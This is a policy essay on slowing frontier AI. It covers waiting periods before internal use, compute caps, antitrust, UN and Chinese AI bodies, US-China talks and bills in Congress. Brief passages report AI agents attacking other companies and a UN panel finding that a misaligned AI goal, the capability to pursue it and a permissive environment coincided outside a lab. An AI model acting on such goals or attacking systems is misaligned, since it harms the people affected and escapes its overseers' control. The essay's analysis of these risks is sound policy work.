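Someone would have to check that a company was really waiting, and *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests how. The developer regularly saves a copy of the model during training and sends an auditor its hash, a short code that identifies the exact version. The wait begins then, and until it ends, staff may use that version only for safety tests. A developer might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which looks significant, so the rule applies to any version that is substantially more capable than the last model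 that completed its wait. The auditor could end the wait early in an emergency, for instance if the model could help stop a harmful system already at large.

The company could continue training during the wait. If training had to pause, annawang argues, developers would save fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused until training resumed.

### How much time a wait gains

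The AI Futures Project has estimated the effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026) gives the median delays in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Delay before AI research is fully automated | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
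| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay gains even less time because it holds up only one training run while the rest of the company's research continues. It postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

A made-up example shows why the gains are small. Suppose each new model takes 120 days to build at today's research speed, and each one doubles the research speed once the company is allowed to use it. During a new model's waiting period, the company continues its research with the best model it is already allowed to use.

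| Model | Day finished, no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 180 | 187 | 210 | 240 |
| Third | 210 | 224 | 270 | 360 |
| Fourth | 225 | 246 | 300 | 435 |

Three waits of 60 days delay the fourth model by 75 days instead of 180, because companies can still use older models for research during the waits. A fixed wait also matters more as research speeds up. It delays the second model by 30 days, and the delay has doubled by the third. The last column corresponds to an earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project that companies should do AI research only with models at least nine months old.

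The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a cruder calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six generations of models separate us from a model that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each generation would gain 84 days. Häggström meant this as a generous estimate, since it assumes no progress during the waits. It is about three times the AI Futures Project's figure for white-collar work.

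Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates are not independent confirmation. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for.

All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide ranges, and the estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A later start or a looser rule would gain less. The underlying model also has a poor recent record, since it assigned less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR reported in November. But a 60-to-90-day wait would gain a year only if the estimates were several times too low, so the conclusion that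 it would gain much less than a year is more reliable than the exact figures.

The figures for Anthropic's 14 days also depend on what its rivals do. If Anthropic waits and OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI may reach the same point first.

### Capping the computing used for research

Lifland would welcome a longer waiting period but prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. A limit on the size of training runs, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, leaves a company free to run thousands of smaller experiments and as many AI researchers as it can afford, while a cap on research computing would restrict both.

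A cap on computing would also avoid a difficult judgement. Amodei's fifth principle includes blocking models that reach certain capabilities unless safety has improved to match. Somebody then has to decide whether safety has improved enough, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to settle disputes about that. An inspector who enforces a cap has to measure only how much computing the company uses and for what purpose.

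In the example above, a cap that halved the speed of research from the start would delay the fourth model from day 225 to day 450, a longer delay than the nine-month wait causes. Halving the computing power might not halve the speed, though, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first. The cap would also have to fall over time. If the AI models that do the research each year need a sixth of the computing they needed the year before to do the same work, the savings will offset a cap at a quarter of today's level in about nine months.

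The hardest part may be telling research from ordinary business. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to run experiments, and it could label an experiment as a product test. A waiting period is easier to police in this respect because it covers a few named models instead of everything the company does. Companies can also try it without new monitoring equipment, which is a good reason to start there.

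### What they had done by December

| Subject | What company leaders said | What had happened by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access, and six companies endorsed evaluators in the accord | METR had worked inside Anthropic and published two reports |
| Waiting before using a new model for research | Amodei wants 60 to 90 days in law, and Anthropic promised 14 | The promise was five days old |
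| Slower development | Four heads of companies supported pacing | Anthropic was delaying one training run, and OpenAI had said in August that it would slow one model over cybersecurity fears |
| A joint limit on the pace of progress | Amodei proposed one among democracies | The accord did not set one |
| Raising money from the public | Altman said OpenAI would wait until it could make confident decisions about safety | OpenAI had put off its share offering, and Anthropic had gone ahead with its own |

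This is some progress, and part of it came quickly. Evaluators got access about a month after it was promised, much faster than any treaty in the earlier comparison. But the companies acted fastest where they had to give up the least. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic was in October, after Amodei had called for a slowdown. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% on the day the waiting period became public, so investors apparently did not expect it to hurt the company.

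Häggström thinks a company must stop at once because of the danger, whatever its competitors do. Others have debated this strategy under the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". If the nearest rival is two months behind, stopping delays the frontier by about two months, roughly what a legal waiting period would gain before AI research is fully automated. The rest of the case is that a leading company giving up its business might frighten governments into acting. Nobody has tried the strategy, so there is little evidence either way. Amodei replies that stopping would leave AI to authoritarian states, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

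### Antitrust law

American law restricts agreements between competitors because they usually harm customers. If companies agreed to delay their best models, subscribers would pay the same price for a worse product. A contract in which each company promises to wait if the others do would therefore carry a legal risk, even though it would give companies the assurance they need to cooperate in a stag hunt.

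Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support, while Altman said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure the talks. The suspicion is understandable, because companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to release models could easily end up discussing prices too.

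Antitrust law explains why there is no joint limit, but not why Anthropic chose 14 days, since a company may wait 60 days on its own. If Congress passed one of the bills before it and required every company to wait, the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

### Charges of self-interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the essay made a case for stopping openly released models and concentrating power in Anthropic. Trent compares pacing to a moat, because a rule that slows everyone down protects whoever is ahead.

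Amodei partly concedes the point by arguing that the companies would lose no commercial advantage by coordinating their pace. That makes them more likely to agree, but it should worry anyone who wants more competition. Still, a rule can serve the companies' interests and be a good rule. American producers of ozone-destroying chemicals supported the Montreal Protocol partly because it would bind their European competitors, and the treaty worked. But governments wrote that treaty and set its limits. Karpf's objection is strongest against a plan in which the companies decide for themselves what pace is slow enough.

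Amodei's second essay partly addresses this by asking for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, agrees with much of the essay in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would probably not ask for either. Mowshowitz still objects to the essay's underlying strategy of leading the race to set an example. Being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but Amodei acknowledges that it also speeds up the field.

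### Washington and Beijing

ABC News lists Trump's opposition among the main obstacles to a slowdown. The president vowed on the day of the accord not to stifle AI, and the White House doesn't want to lose the American lead over China. The plan began with companies acting alone, but a waiting period set by law needs Congress and the president, who have shown little interest in slowing AI.

That is why Nikola Jurkovic, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), recommends pressuring the companies directly. Jurkovic reads METR's assessment as strong evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away, and thinks that avoiding a catastrophe may require aggressive pacing or a pause within six to twelve months. Jurkovic thinks lobbying the federal government would be among the most promising routes only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. California's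 state government looks like a better prospect.

Amodei argues that slowing AI progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage. He thinks the easiest global agreement would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting rival powers to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent. In the meantime, he argues, the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China.

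Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. If the lead were nine months, a waiting period that delayed the United States by up to five months would leave it ahead even if China did not slow down. A slowdown of three years would do so only if China slowed down too. The AI Futures Project would therefore have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then have the United States try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

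## Governments' attempts to build institutions for AI

A deal on AI between the United States and China would need institutions that neither government has built. Governments have set up several international bodies for AI since 2023, some of them quickly, but none can inspect a data centre or stop a training run. The quick creation of some of these bodies therefore mainly shows how fast states can agree when they commit to little.

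### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024, members of the United Nations promised in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. Chesterman, who had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the panel first met on 3 March 2026, about seventeen months after the compact.

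The UN scientific panel's 40 experts assess evidence but have no mandate to tell governments what to do. They warned that governments need clear evidence to act well but may get it too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The experts did react quickly to the summer's attack on Hugging Face, publishing a brief less than eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The experts do not predict a severe loss of control, but they also refuse to treat uncertainty about one as a sign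 that AI will stay controllable. Because the experts come from every region, rival governments may trust their account more than one from an American company or its evaluators.

Governments can agree on the science of a problem long before they agree on what to do about it. They created the UN's climate panel in 1988, but the framework treaty on climate didn't take effect until 1994, and it set no binding limits on emissions. On the same timetable, a framework treaty on AI would take effect around the end of 2030.

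Governments, companies, academics and campaigners met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Dialogue has no power to make rules. In November its new co-chairs were planning the second session, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

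### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

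China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement on 6 November, less than four months after the signing. 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that China was the first country to ratify, that WAICO has 38 founding members, and that China is still working to get it running. 经济日报's commentary *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) presents the quick ratification as proof that China understands AI governance is urgent.

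However, WAICO's planned work has little to do with catastrophic risk. 新华社's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) describes WAICO's priority as helping developing countries through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It would also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. According to the same report, joining will not put unnecessary constraints on governments' AI development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) includes safe and trustworthy AI among WAICO's objectives, but members give up almost nothing by signing. That helps explain why so many signed so soon. Barrett's treaty model predicts large memberships when joining requires little of members.

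China also offers members training. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports a promise of 5,000 places for developing countries over five years. This is more useful to a country with few AI engineers than taking part in discussions of frontier models it can't build.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with fourteen other AI institutions and agreements. They scored how strongly each one emphasised various principles, and calculated its orientation as

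(sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Institution | Orientation | Machinery in place (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 0 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | −1.5 | 4 |
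| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 5 |

Writing before the WAICO agreement was signed, Guey and colleagues conclude that the organization would be the center of a second pole in AI governance, open to every state and focused on development. The agreement sets out WAICO's purposes, membership and decision procedures, so WAICO would probably now score at least three for machinery.

The orientation score is less useful for judging whether WAICO could help prevent a catastrophe, because it combines rights with safety. China and the United States disagree deeply about political rights, but both would be harmed by an AI that nobody could control. A body that ignored rights and took safety very seriously could therefore suit both countries, yet it would score the same as one that did the opposite.

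### Speeches at the United Nations

AI dominated the opening week of the General Assembly in September 2026. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) is a response to the week's events from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. On Monday, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Security Council for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

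The 22 countries make up about 11% of the UN's members, and a declaration doesn't bind them. The Security Council matters more, because it can bind every country without waiting for ratification. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, it ordered all states to cut off money to terrorists. In April 2004, seven months after President Bush proposed the idea, it ordered them to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. Both orders came far faster than treaties do. The panel's brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security, which is the Council's job. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and Trump had rejected the whole idea the day before the company heads spoke.

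Discussion of military AI has gone on for more than a decade without leading to treaty negotiations. Chesterman notes that a UN expert called for a moratorium on robotic and AI weapons in 2013. In September 2026, ministers at a forum in New York were still asking states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible and easy to make, since neither wanted to give the decision to a machine. The agreement did not provide for inspectors to check that either country kept it.

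The most recent exchanges have been about distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing this. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

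The quarrel makes agreement harder, but it is also relevant to how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. If that is right, a pause by American companies would slow their Chinese rivals too, because there would be no better models to copy. People familiar with the Chinese developers called distillation only one of several factors, in which case a pause would slow them less. A government could learn a good deal about which view is right by watching Chinese progress during a short American delay.

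The two countries have no agreed channel for checking each other's AI development. Barnett advises opening talks now, which would at least let their engineers start testing inspection methods before the governments agree on what limits, if any, inspectors would enforce.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

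The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the plan an advantage over WAICO or a coalition of democracies. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations have no legal force. It also has no inspectors, so other bodies would have to carry out the independent checks.

Britain announced the first AI Safety Summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration. Five months was enough time to agree on a statement of shared concern, and Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute at about the same time. But Chesterman recalls that two years later both countries had renamed their institutes. "Safety" had also been replaced by "action" in the name of the 2025 follow-up meeting, which many attendees thought was more like a trade show.

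Burnham is also putting the international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. This order avoids a British law that conflicts with the compact. But if other countries delay the compact, they also delay the British law, although Parliament could pass one without anyone's permission.

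### Four proposals in Congress

The United States has the most influence over frontier AI, since most of the leading companies are American. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth proposal would ban superintelligence.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Distinctive features |
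|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with listed "precursor" traits, a pause in advanced development, and a Department of Artificial Intelligence |

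None of these is law. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. In the new Congress, a bill will usually need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Companies that want a single national rule may also object to the three regulatory proposals because they leave stronger state laws in force.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals for pacing, because it could restrict how quickly AI improves. But most of its measures would take effect only eighteen months after it became law. If it became law on the first day of the new session, they would take effect in July 2028. If it became law in July 2027, they would take effect in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of dangerous superintelligence each year implies a 46% chance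 that it would arrive during the eighteen-month delay.

Some delay is reasonable. A new regulator has to hire staff, write tests and decide which models to examine, and companies can't comply until the rules are written. But disclosure requirements can take effect much sooner. In September 2025, California's governor signed a law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law took effect three months later.

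The ban has a different difficulty. It would need to define superintelligence before anyone has built it, so it lists traits that might lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that this could make existing systems illegal. Supporters might welcome that, but businesses that use those systems would then oppose the ban. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban for the next Congress, on AI that builds better AI. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning.

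### The case that momentum is growing

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a unique window of opportunity" in politics, because visible risks, the first economic effects and a public backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to do more about AI. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly which dangers to legislate against. Congress can take several years to act, while Amodei thought AI might become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two.

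Amodei proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would examine every AI model above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block any model that failed. The testers could work for the government or for private organisations that it authorised and inspected.

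Events since June partly support him. All three regulatory proposals in Congress would establish evaluations and a power to block models, and the SAFE AI Act goes further. These ideas have advanced quickly, given that most legislators would have considered them extreme in 2024. But it's hard to separate the effect of his argument from the effect of OpenAI's agents attacking other companies a month later. The bills also still have to pass, which takes much more political support than writing them.

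Aguirre is encouraged by the speeches at the UN but wants every country to act immediately. The Future of Life Institute's demands include licences before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. A country can exclude a company without a treaty or US approval. The threat of exclusion will be much stronger from a large market such as the European Union, because a company might abandon a small one.

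### The case against

Chesterman mainly objects that calls for "us" to govern AI seldom explain why those with power would agree. Governments control markets and can force companies to obey, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. Both may have little reason to use these powers for a common end. The objection applies to the new UN bodies, which can inform governments and companies but can't change what either stands to gain.

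Rivalry may also be dividing the institutions. Amodei's essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chip-making equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally all eventually would. WAICO, by contrast, offers membership with no test of a country's values. A country can in principle belong to both, since WAICO allows its members to cooperate with anyone. The danger is that each side will treat its own organisation as the right place to discuss safety, and that the United States and China will never negotiate limits with each other.

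A coalition can form faster than a universal treaty because fewer countries have to agree, but it may also entrench the position of its first members. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other countries belonged to none. Guey and colleagues gave six of the eight Western-led institutions and agreements in their comparison a score of zero for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries. Governments that expect their countries to remain disadvantaged by that gap have little reason to help enforce the rules.

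Building institutions hastily can also protect leading companies from smaller competitors. Suppose a safety review costs $20 million. That adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Exempting training runs below a computing threshold would spare the smaller company, but regulators may have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and then the smaller company would have to pay too. The government could reduce this problem by funding the reviews.

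Amodei also argues for care because Anthropic found with its own safety policy that requirements written in advance could take up 95% of the compliance effort and achieve very little, while some of the biggest risks were missing. A company can rewrite its policy in a week, but a statute is harder to change. This supports giving a regulator broad powers with a compulsory review more than waiting, because the regulator would learn which tests are useful by running them.

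### Lead times compared with the deadlines

| Institution | Starting point | What happened next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | First met in March 2026 | 17 months |
| Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | First met in July 2026 | 21 months |
| WAICO | China's proposal, July 2025 | Not yet operating | 16 months so far |
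| Council of Europe convention | Feasibility study, 2019 | Opened for signature in September 2024 | About 5 years |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Power to fine makers of general-purpose models due in August 2026 | 64 months |

The last two created legal duties and took about three times as long as the UN bodies. Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024) describes the Council of Europe convention, which 57 countries negotiated, as a treaty to protect human rights. It was not designed to limit frontier AI, and a treaty with that aim would probably be harder to agree on.

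In June, Amodei estimated that powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If work on a new body started today and took as long as the UN panel did, the body would be meeting by May 2028, just inside that period. A regulator that took as long as the EU's would have its powers in April 2032. The SAFE AI Act could start almost four years earlier, in July 2028, but that is still after Amodei's range.

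Burnham has given no date, but warns that AI may soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Even if G20 leaders endorse the Manchester Compact in 2027, each country will still have to turn the Compact's principles into law. WAICO faces no comparable deadline, because training courses for engineers are useful whenever they start. On Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation, there would be time to build all of these institutions, and probably to retry any that failed.

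Governments that believe the shorter forecasts could introduce the quick measures before the slow ones. Congress could require incident reports and access for outside evaluators within three months, because California already collects such reports and METR already works inside Anthropic. The new regulator could then take eighteen months to develop its tests without leaving companies unsupervised.
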